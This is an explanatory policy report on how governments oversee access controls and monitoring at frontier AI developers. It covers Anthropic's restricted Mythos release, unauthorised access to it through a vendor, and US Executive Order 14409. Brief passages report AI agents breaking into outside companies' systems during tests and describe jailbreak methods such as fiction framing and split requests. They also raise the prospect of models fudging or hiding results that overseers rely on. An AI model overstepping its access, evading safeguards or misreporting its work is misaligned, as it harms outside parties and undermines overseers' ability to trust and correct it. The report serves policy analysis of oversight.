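# Government Oversight of Access Controls and Monitoring at Frontier AI Companies

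## What access controls and monitoring are, and what it means to answer for them

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models and sell access to them. An access control is any rule or technical barrier that determines who may use a model or which of its abilities they may use. Monitoring means recording and reviewing what users, staff and AI agents do with a model, so that the company can detect misuse or unsafe behaviour. AI agents are models that act through software tools over many steps with little human direction. Unless a government intervenes, each company chooses its own access controls and decides how closely to monitor. Governments began to oversee these decisions only recently, through statutes, executive orders, company promises and private pressure.

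A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines it as a model that can do a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models in existence. This standard shifts as models improve and is hard to apply to a model still in training, so laws usually set a threshold of computing power instead. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) set a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, to apply until the Commerce Department chose different criteria.

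A developer can calculate computing power in advance, but it is only a proxy for what the finished model can do. The order therefore also defined the models it targeted by their dangerous abilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to obtain biological weapons, or finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. A model with such an ability met the definition even if its developer sold it with safeguards meant to block it, which was sensible because safeguards can fail.

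The developer is the company that trains a frontier model and offers it to others. EU law calls this company the "provider".

### Hosted models and public weights

Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model weights, and whoever holds that file can run the model. When the developer hosts the model, the file stays on computers that the developer or a cloud partner operates, and customers send requests and receive answers. Because each request arrives at a machine under the developer's control, the developer can check who is asking, refuse the request, keep a copy of it, close the account or withdraw the model.

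A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all of these controls. Anyone who has downloaded the file can run it on a private machine, where the developer cannot monitor its use. Licence terms may forbid certain uses but do not physically prevent them, and a moderately skilled user can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. A cloud company that hosts the model can add its own checks, but a user who dislikes them can run the same file elsewhere. The developer also cannot recall copies that have already been distributed.

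These controls work only for hosted models whose weights stay secret. A thief who copies the weights can use the model as freely as someone who downloaded a model's weights lawfully, so every other control depends on protecting the weights.

Whether developers should publish weights at all is still disputed. Seven companies promised the White House in 2023 to release weights "only when intended", and GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that the companies gave no details on how they would decide. Advocates of open release argue that it makes developers easier to hold to account and lets outsiders help with safety. Opponents worry about misuse, and both sides have commercial motives. In *Locked Down*, an August 2026 commentary, Leicht expects that open models on consumer hardware will eventually pose today's frontier risks if nobody intervenes. If so, controls on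 hosted models delay those risks, and the length of the delay depends on how far open models lag behind hosted ones.

### Who gets in

Most AI products require only an email address and perhaps a payment card to sign up. In a restricted release, such as that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the model is available only to customers whom the developer or a government has approved. A customer identity check establishes who users are, and where necessary their nationality or purpose, before they get access.

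The 2023 White House order gives an idea of what an identity check can collect. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring foreign resellers of American cloud computing to record a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, along with the IP address and time of each login. These rules would cover rented computing power, not accounts with a model's developer. An engineer at a water company who wants a model to look for flaws in the company's own software might have to send a passport scan and a letter from her employer, while a hobbyist with a credit card would get the ordinary version of the model.

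Employees and contractors also need access to test models, grade answers and look for faults, and some have more access than any customer. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes evaluations in which researchers work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the safeguards of the public product. A malicious insider could use such access to mount a cyberattack, or could pass the weights to a foreign government. Screening customers does not address these risks, so internal use, meaning the developer's own use of a model before or after release, needs separate rules on which employees may use which model and with whose approval. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

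### What users may do

Users who have access to a model still face safeguards, which are measures to stop it from helping with dangerous requests. One kind is trained into the model's weights. The developer shows the model many dangerous requests and reinforces refusals until it also refuses similar requests that were not in the training material. This works imperfectly, and users can get past a model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompting methods such as presenting a request as fiction or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces.

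Developers use classifiers, separate programs that score requests and answers for danger and block any that score above a chosen level. Because a classifier sits outside the model, the developer can adjust it without retraining the model, or switch it off for trusted customers. The developer can therefore sell the same model with more or fewer safeguards.

A chatbot should tell users which household cleaners they must never mix, but it should refuse to explain how to get the most gas out of them in a closed room. Many requests fall between these two, and for those the developer has to weigh the risk that a strict classifier turns away a nurse with a real question about overdoses against the risk that a lax one helps a poisoner.

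### What the company records

Logs typically show which account sent each request, when it was sent, the model's response and which tools the model used. Data retention refers to how long the company keeps these logs. Longer retention helps investigators but reduces users' privacy. A hospital or law firm may well want its logs deleted immediately, but then nobody can reconstruct what happened.

Misuse detection means searching this material for signs of trouble. Software flags suspicious traffic, reviewers examine it, and the company may suspend the account. Suppose an accounting firm's account is used for a year to ask about spreadsheets, and then one night to send four thousand requests about other firms' login pages. A classifier that judges each request separately might let them all through, but the pattern would be obvious in the logs. The weakness of this method is that the user may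 already have the answers by the time a reviewer reads the logs.

### What limits the developer's own agents

None of the checks on customers apply to an AI agent working inside the company. These agents do much of the work. Transformer cites Anthropic's disclosure in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of the company's internal code. Developers can confine an agent to an isolated environment (a sandbox), give it few permissions, require human approval for certain actions, and run a second system that monitors the agent and can stop it. For example, an engineer might leave an agent to fix a bug overnight with permission to edit one folder, no internet access, and an instruction to wait for a colleague to approve the change in the morning.

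AI agents that entered outside systems during company tests have made access controls and monitoring a public concern. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the danger to a test flight that crashes onto people who were not on board. A less obvious problem is that models now help build and monitor their successors. A model that fudged results or hid inconvenient ones could corrupt the records that the developer's staff rely on.

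### Four questions for comparing cases

A developer answers for its controls if someone outside the company can demand an account of them, check whether the account is true, and impose consequences for failure. The arrangements that governments have tried vary considerably in how much of this they provide, and can be compared using four questions.

Developers usually decide on access themselves, even where they have made promises to governments. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies promised to publish a safety framework, which is a written policy for assessing severe risks, limiting them and deciding on release. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. But under the text of the UK and Republic of Korea governments, the companies themselves assess whether the remaining risk is low enough. A government can instead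 make the decision itself, by issuing a formal order or putting private pressure on a company.

A developer's duty to report to the government may cover plans before training, test results before release, or incidents afterwards. An incident report is a notice to a public authority, often due within a fixed time, that something dangerous has happened with a model.

Checking a developer's account is difficult because the developer holds most of the evidence and much of the expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, describes a compromise in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get the power to verify what the companies claim. The report argues that the law should first produce evidence, because early rules may entrench the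 wrong policy and late ones leave people exposed. This is a reasonable bet if verification actually happens, but verification may get harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours compulsory audits, told the AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their reasons for acting are getting harder to understand (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

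If the controls fail, the consequences could range from bad publicity to fines, damages and an order to withdraw the model. Voluntary promises can also have consequences. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to confirm that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

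### Reporting, testing, auditing, licensing and liability

A reporting duty requires a developer to give an authority certain information, on a schedule or after an event. On its own, it gives the authority only the developer's account. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), proposed by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would have required developers to report every quarter. According to Arnold & Porter (2024), developers that failed to report could have faced a compulsory demand for information or criminal prosecution.

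In testing, a government or another outside body examines the model and its safeguards, usually before customers receive it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does this by agreement with developers. Its US counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which WilmerHale lists under a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Agreement can be a weak basis for testing. Four developers agreed at a 2023 summit in Britain to open their systems to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not given the UK institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

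In an independent audit, an outside body examines the company as well as the model, checking whether the developer's claims are true and whether it has met its duties. For example, an auditor might check whether the logs a developer promised in its safety framework exist.

Under a licensing system, a developer cannot release a model until the authority approves it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would introduce licensing for advanced models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* (Bhutia) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who draws an analogy with aircraft to argue for a similar power to block or recall models that fail high safety standards. Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the risks of a general-purpose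 technology are too varied for one licensing body, and that such a body would concentrate power and attract political pressure. He would have private organisations verify safety claims instead. The aircraft analogy is weakest on the variety of risks, because a frontier model, unlike an aircraft, has thousands of uses. Ball's objection has less force against a licence confined to a few severe dangers.

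Liability means the developer must compensate people its model has harmed. It applies only after the harm, and only if the injured party can show what caused it, which may depend on logs that only the developer has. A fine, by contrast, goes to the state and may punish the developer for missing a report even if nobody was hurt.

### From the 2023 order to the interventions of 2026

Under the executive order of 30 October 2023, developers of the most powerful models had to tell the federal government about their training plans, the ownership and protection of their weights, and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department surveyed developers in January 2024 and proposed quarterly reporting that September, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). The companies' own commitments remained.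 Seven companies had made commitments on security testing, the protection of weights and public reports on their systems in July 2023 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). Sixteen had signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and more had joined by February 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). In 2026 the US government began to intervene directly. In June Anthropic had to cut off access to its latest models after the Commerce Department invoked export controls, and OpenAI reportedly came under White House pressure to narrow a release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) notes that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks, and cites legal scholars who consider such "presidential regulation"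 less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rules. By August the administration was also asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, under a testing framework that it did not plan to publish (Semafor, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*). Federal measures nevertheless stayed largely voluntary, while California, New York and Illinois passed binding duties (Tam, *United States*). The distinction between voluntary and binding measures is becoming less clear. The accord that AI executives signed with Trump in September is voluntary, but Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that the White House's SI Force (short for "super intelligence") had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

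## Claude Mythos Preview: a company decides who may use a model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to offer to the public. Anthropic had concluded that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It therefore set up a programme called Project Glasswing and gave the model to organisations it chose, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable.

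Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists twelve organisations: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. They include a bank, a non-profit foundation and the model's developer, although press reports often call them twelve technology partners. Anthropic also gave the model to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. It offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay for access.

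Anthropic limited who could use the model because it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anyone with the model could find such flaws too, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic feared that large AI-driven cyberattacks would increase that year.

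Most of this evidence came from a company with a product to sell. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the announcement "fear-based marketing". But it also reports that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, which is hard to dismiss as advertising.

Anthropic wanted to eventually sell models of this class widely, but first it needed safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. When it published *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) on 2 June, it still had no safeguards that it considered strong enough, and to its knowledge neither did any other developer. A defender and an attacker may send the same request to find a flaw, and Anthropic could not yet control what customers would do with the model, so it chose them carefully.

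The June announcement added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. On 6 October Anthropic opened an enlarged Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams can apply for three levels of access. It said that Glasswing members would move to the Specialized Access level. Far more organisations can now get access than in April, but Anthropic still decides which ones do.

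### The unauthorised access

Outsiders were using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks later, on 21 April, citing one unnamed person and documents its reporters had seen. The users were a handful of people in a private online forum. They got in through a system that Anthropic reserves for outside vendors, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one of them worked for a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic, and that the group combined that person's access with some guesswork.

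Bloomberg's source said that the group had used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity, and backed this up with screenshots and a live demonstration. This is good evidence that the group had access to the model, but much weaker evidence of what the group did with it over two weeks, which only a full set of logs could show.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It told CBS News that it had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems (CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). VKTR pointed out that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut the group off, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings since, and it did not mention the incident when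 it expanded the programme in June. No public authority appears to have published an inquiry either. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which leaves open whether its own monitoring had noticed the group before Bloomberg did.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the participating companies probably had access. His warning is fair, since a restricted release can grow until it is no longer restricted, but it does not quite fit this incident. The reported route ran through a vendor that helps Anthropic develop its models, not a Glasswing customer, so checks on customers would not have caught it. Lindner also said that if a random online forum could get in, China already had, but he offered no evidence beyond that inference.

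No public duty clearly covered the contractor's lapse. US federal measures were voluntary, and the security promises that Anthropic and other companies made to the White House in 2023 were mainly about model weights, which nobody says the group took. California already required developers to report certain safety incidents, but nobody has said that this group did any harm. It was doubtful whether the EU AI Act's duties applied to a model that Anthropic had not put on the market. Britain had no statute on frontier models.

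That leaves the contract between Anthropic and its vendor, which presumably required the vendor to control its workers' access. The terms are not public, and only Anthropic could enforce them. A bank or hospital with reason to worry about who had been using Mythos had no obvious way to demand an explanation.

### What governments could see

The US government had the closest view of the model. Anthropic said at the launch that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, and it consulted the government again before the June expansion. Later that month, an official said Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during a red-team test, which is an authorised mock attack (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

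UK AISI then tested the model and published its assessment within a week of the launch. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step cyberattack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Indian Express. The institute considered the model a significant advance on earlier ones but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems. A success rate of three in ten still matters because an attacker can usually try more than once, and PYMNTS's *Uninvited Users Access Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) describes inconsistent success as a baseline from which later systems will improve.

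This assessment gave the public a test of Anthropic's claims by a body that was not selling the model, and it gave British ministers a basis for action. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the institute had already acted on its findings.

Governments in the EU had almost nothing comparable. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic (The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*). The talks gave the BSI some insight into how the model worked, but no chance to test it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would not say whether it was in contact with the company. The European Commission's AI Office talked regularly with Anthropic under a code of practice the company had signed, but the Commission did not answer when asked whether those talks covered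 Mythos.

In the spring, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems on which European banks and governments depend, The Next Web reported. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The Commission responded that it would secure access if needed once the AI Office could enforce the AI Act, from August (IAPP). *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that the EU still had no access on 12 May.

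The company and the Commission met in San Francisco on 29 May. Three days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. ENISA had been offered the model but did not yet have it, and the EU first had to set up a secure way of using it, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cited a source who said that agreeing on these arrangements was now the priority. It was still unclear how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. ENISA also had reason to be careful, because an agency that uses a hosted model to examine its own weak points sends information about them to the company that hosts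 it.

About three months after the offer, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. The US export controls of June had temporarily blocked access to this later version. By the time of the Commission's confirmation, Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA did not have (Techzine). Assessing an older model still helps people who patch networks, but it is less useful for judging what attackers may soon be able to do.

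Financial authorities seem to have gained less access. Central banks in the Asia-Pacific region had voiced concern in April, after similar warnings in Europe, Britain and the United States. The Commission's confirmation covered only ENISA, and there is no public sign that the European Central Bank obtained the model. JPMorganChase had been among the first to use it. Banks are supposed to tell their supervisors about their weaknesses, but a supervisor without the model cannot easily tell whether a bank has looked hard enough for them.

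### Britain's access by agreement

UK AISI tests models because developers agree to it, so Britain's early access did not come from stronger law. No statute lets the institute demand a model, set a deadline or insist on the newest version. Its competence attracts developers. It has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, including well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By April it had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch, according to The Decoder.

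The AI Office had more than 125 staff, but in the autumn of 2025 it was struggling to hire because its pay scales were rigid and its procedures so slow that candidates took other jobs while they waited. The Decoder concludes that Europe's problem was less too much regulation than the lack of a body that could work with developers at the same technical level. That is a persuasive account of April 2026, when Anthropic had no obligation to either side and chose the testers it knew. It would be less persuasive as a general rule, because Britain's arrangement depends on developers' willingness to take part, and most of those that promised access in 2023 were slow to give it.

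Nothing in British law would prevent a developer from leaving the arrangement. Ministers have considered putting oversight of frontier AI into law, but the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 contained no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, but it cannot oblige the government to introduce legislation.

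### Whether a developer should decide alone

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Politico he found it deeply concerning that technology companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle these risks. He wanted ways for governments or other outside parties to review the technology. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who advised the Commission on its code of practice, was similarly concerned that a private company controlled a model with such far-reaching effects, and called for agreed rules on disclosure and oversight. Their complaint that nobody outside Anthropic had the authority to judge its decision applies even if the decision was a good one.

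EU law does not usually let manufacturers make critical deployment decisions on their own. A commentary in Tech Policy Press compares frontier models with products where this is the norm, such as medicines, aircraft, chemicals and medical devices. It also notes that OpenAI had just announced a similarly capable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, with far looser restrictions. The second argument seems stronger, because if one developer holds a model back and its competitor sells something similar more freely, the public gets the protection that the less cautious company chooses.

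The main argument for letting the developer act first is that it saves time. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. If it had waited for a public body to decide who should get Mythos, defenders would have lost part of a short head start. By early June the first partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Requiring official approval before anyone could use the model would have delayed repairs as well as attacks. Anthropic also knew the model better than anyone else in April, and most of the European agencies that might have made the decision had barely spoken to the company.

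This is a good argument for holding the model back and starting quickly with a few partners, but a weaker one for letting the company keep choosing whom to protect. That choice favours some countries and industries over others, and Anthropic has commercial relationships with many of the candidates. Urgency also becomes a weaker reason as the weeks pass. By May several governments were asking for the model, and Anthropic could have consulted them about which members to add next without delaying the partners already at work. It did consult the US government, so the question had become which governments had a say.

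CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, concludes that the EU should not have to ask a private American company for permission to examine a threat to its own infrastructure. It wants the AI Office to be able to test offensive cyber abilities itself, without relying on what developers report. But skilled testers are of little use without a model to test, as the BSI found. Britain had the testers but no legal right to the model. The EU had too few testers, though it was about to acquire legal powers.

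Laura Caroli, who helped to draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had little role because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the European market, where binding obligations would have applied. However, Commission guidelines treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance when that use is essential to a service offered in the EU, and in April the Commission was still examining what EU law meant for Mythos. If Caroli is right, a developer that withholds a model from general sale because it considers the model too dangerous may face less supervision than one that sells a safer model to everyone.

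Anthropic suggested in its launch statement that an independent body bringing together companies and public organisations might, in the medium term, be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like this one. It did not say who should set up the body or whether it could overrule a developer.

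## Executive Order 14409: voluntary testing before release in the United States

On 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It set up a voluntary procedure through which a developer can show a powerful model to the federal government before releasing it and agree with officials on who should get access next. The public can see very little of how the procedure works.

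The government was already testing unreleased models. CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and in May 2026 it renegotiated both and reached new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reported that developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can look for national security risks in the model itself. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

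The order created a second channel alongside this one and put security agencies in charge of it. CAISI does not appear in the text, and its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has only a consulting role.

### From the benchmark to the trusted partners

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tasks that measures how capable AI models are at advanced cyber operations. A model above a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, CISA's director and others.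 The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), takes it to mean both.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". This access comes before the first outside customers receive the model, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. If the order had applied to Mythos Preview, the government's access would have come before Cisco or JPMorganChase received the model in April. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer a week.

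The order does not specify what the government receives, which could be anything from an account on the developer's servers to a copy of the model's weights. Access is subject to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider threats. But the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer worried about leaks would need to secure those protections in a separate agreement.

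The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the order sets no criteria for choosing partners and no rule for settling disagreements. A separate clause directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Such organisations were not prominent among Glasswing's first members.

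Whether the procedure covers a model depends only on the model's cyber ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through making a pathogen would fall outside the procedure, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this as a continuing shift from model safety towards security against external threats.

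The order also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, led by the Treasury. If several companies use powerful models to scan the same widely used program, they may report the same flaw many times and overwhelm the people who have to fix it. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real and decide which patches should go out first. Companies take part in this voluntarily too.

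Finally, the order rules out reading its testing section as authority for any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models. The government could still block a release under other powers, because another clause preserves federal departments' existing legal powers. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of these, export controls, against two of Anthropic's models.

### What changed after the May draft

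Trump had been due to sign a nearly identical order on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published the draft and quoted his explanation that he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly warned him that reviews could slow innovation and that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied against the order, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged Trump to sign.

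The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days. The signed order cut this to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. It also named the Commerce Secretary among the officials to consult, where the draft had named the director of NIST instead. Little else changed, and the draft already contained the clause against licensing.

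Sacks called the shorter window a "game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their releases (Insurance Journal, 2026). BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought that Sacks had won only a delay, since Trump had signed practically the same document. Cooksey is right about the text, but 60 days matter a great deal to companies that release new models every few months, and they matter to testers too. UK AISI published its assessment of Mythos within a week of the launch, so a month may be enough to measure what a model can do, though it may not be enough to repair weak safeguards and test them again.

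### The framework of August 2026

The order left the working details to a framework, due by 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been complete by the deadline and talks with industry about next steps were under way. The official told Axios that the administration was dealing with "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three that had commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official said that the government need not broadcast everything that is unclassified.

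Almost everything else comes from unnamed people who knew what officials told companies at the White House on 4 August. Most of the details below come from *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

| Point | Text of the order | Leaked accounts of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a threshold of cyber ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks; neither term clearly defined |
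| Open-weight models | No exemption | Excluded |
| Who is in charge | NSA director makes the determination | Officials from several bodies carry out the review |
| What the government gets | Access for up to 30 days, in no specified form | A version close to release, in a high-security environment with detailed access logs |
| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose together | Names unknown; unclear whether foreign governments qualify |

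The exemption for open-weight models is the oddest of these details, because nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release matters more for open models than for hosted ones. The exemption also covers many of the Chinese models that most worry US officials. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed to the large overlap between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. But ending the exemption would probably burden only American open-weight developers, since a Chinese developer would be unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model. The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies they were considering adding open models.

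Axios reported another leaked detail, that employees' access to a model would be limited during the review. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use for up to a month, which few other proposals have attempted. But the review begins only when a developer is preparing a release, so a company could use a powerful model internally for half a year beforehand without the procedure applying. An unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July.

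### Which models the government has seen

The government received access to several models before the framework existed. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which officials examined after restricting them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the government worked on closely with the company before its July launch. Google said it had also given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. These arrangements were separate from the framework and are not among its results.

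The clearest case since August is OpenAI's Astra. In early September, Sam Altman said the company had submitted it for review and called the process "productive". This account comes from the developer whose model was under review. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. Other models may therefore have been reviewed without the public knowing.

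CAISI used to publish some of its evaluations but has stopped. Mahasenan (2026), in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*, reported in June that the White House had ordered it to stop on national security grounds. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) confirms that publication stopped, but not why. By November the centre had a new name, no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with its findings, while others hope being closer to the president will bring it more money and influence.

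The centre still develops tests. With Scale AI, it produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it and found that they usually answered even questions they identified as potentially dangerous (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). The work is useful because the order leaves out chemical dangers. But Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked the AP what role government testing would play if developers also hired outside evaluators, as six companies promised in a White House accord in September.

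### What secrecy protects

The main defence of the secrecy is national security, and it is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. Published tasks would show attackers which abilities the government fears. The tasks could also end up in training data, and a model trained on a test can score well on it without having the ability it is meant to measure. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that governments need their own tests for this reason.

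Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. His distinction seems right, because publishing how the government chooses trusted partners, how it protects weights or which models it has reviewed would not make the benchmark easier to pass. Some people at the August meeting said the framework was being withheld because it was still changing, but agencies often publish drafts for that reason.

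The framework's secrecy disadvantages customers and some developers. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that a hospital choosing between two models cannot learn which tests the government ran, what counted as a pass or how the models compared. Developers outside the August briefings have to plan without knowing whether their next model will qualify, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. In September a coalition from left and right asked for the framework to be published. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation requested it under freedom of information law, arguing that final agency decisions are public records.

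Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, and that nobody outside the agency validates the result. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres do not depend on developers for money, and they have secure facilities, so they could examine the benchmark while it stayed classified. The federation accepts that this would take extra time, which is hard to fit into a 30-day window. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which should take few resources.

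### How voluntary the scheme is

The order does not require developers to submit their models for testing. It also does not stop a developer that submits a model from releasing it the day after being told it is dangerous. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", which is close to the truth as a description of its legal force.

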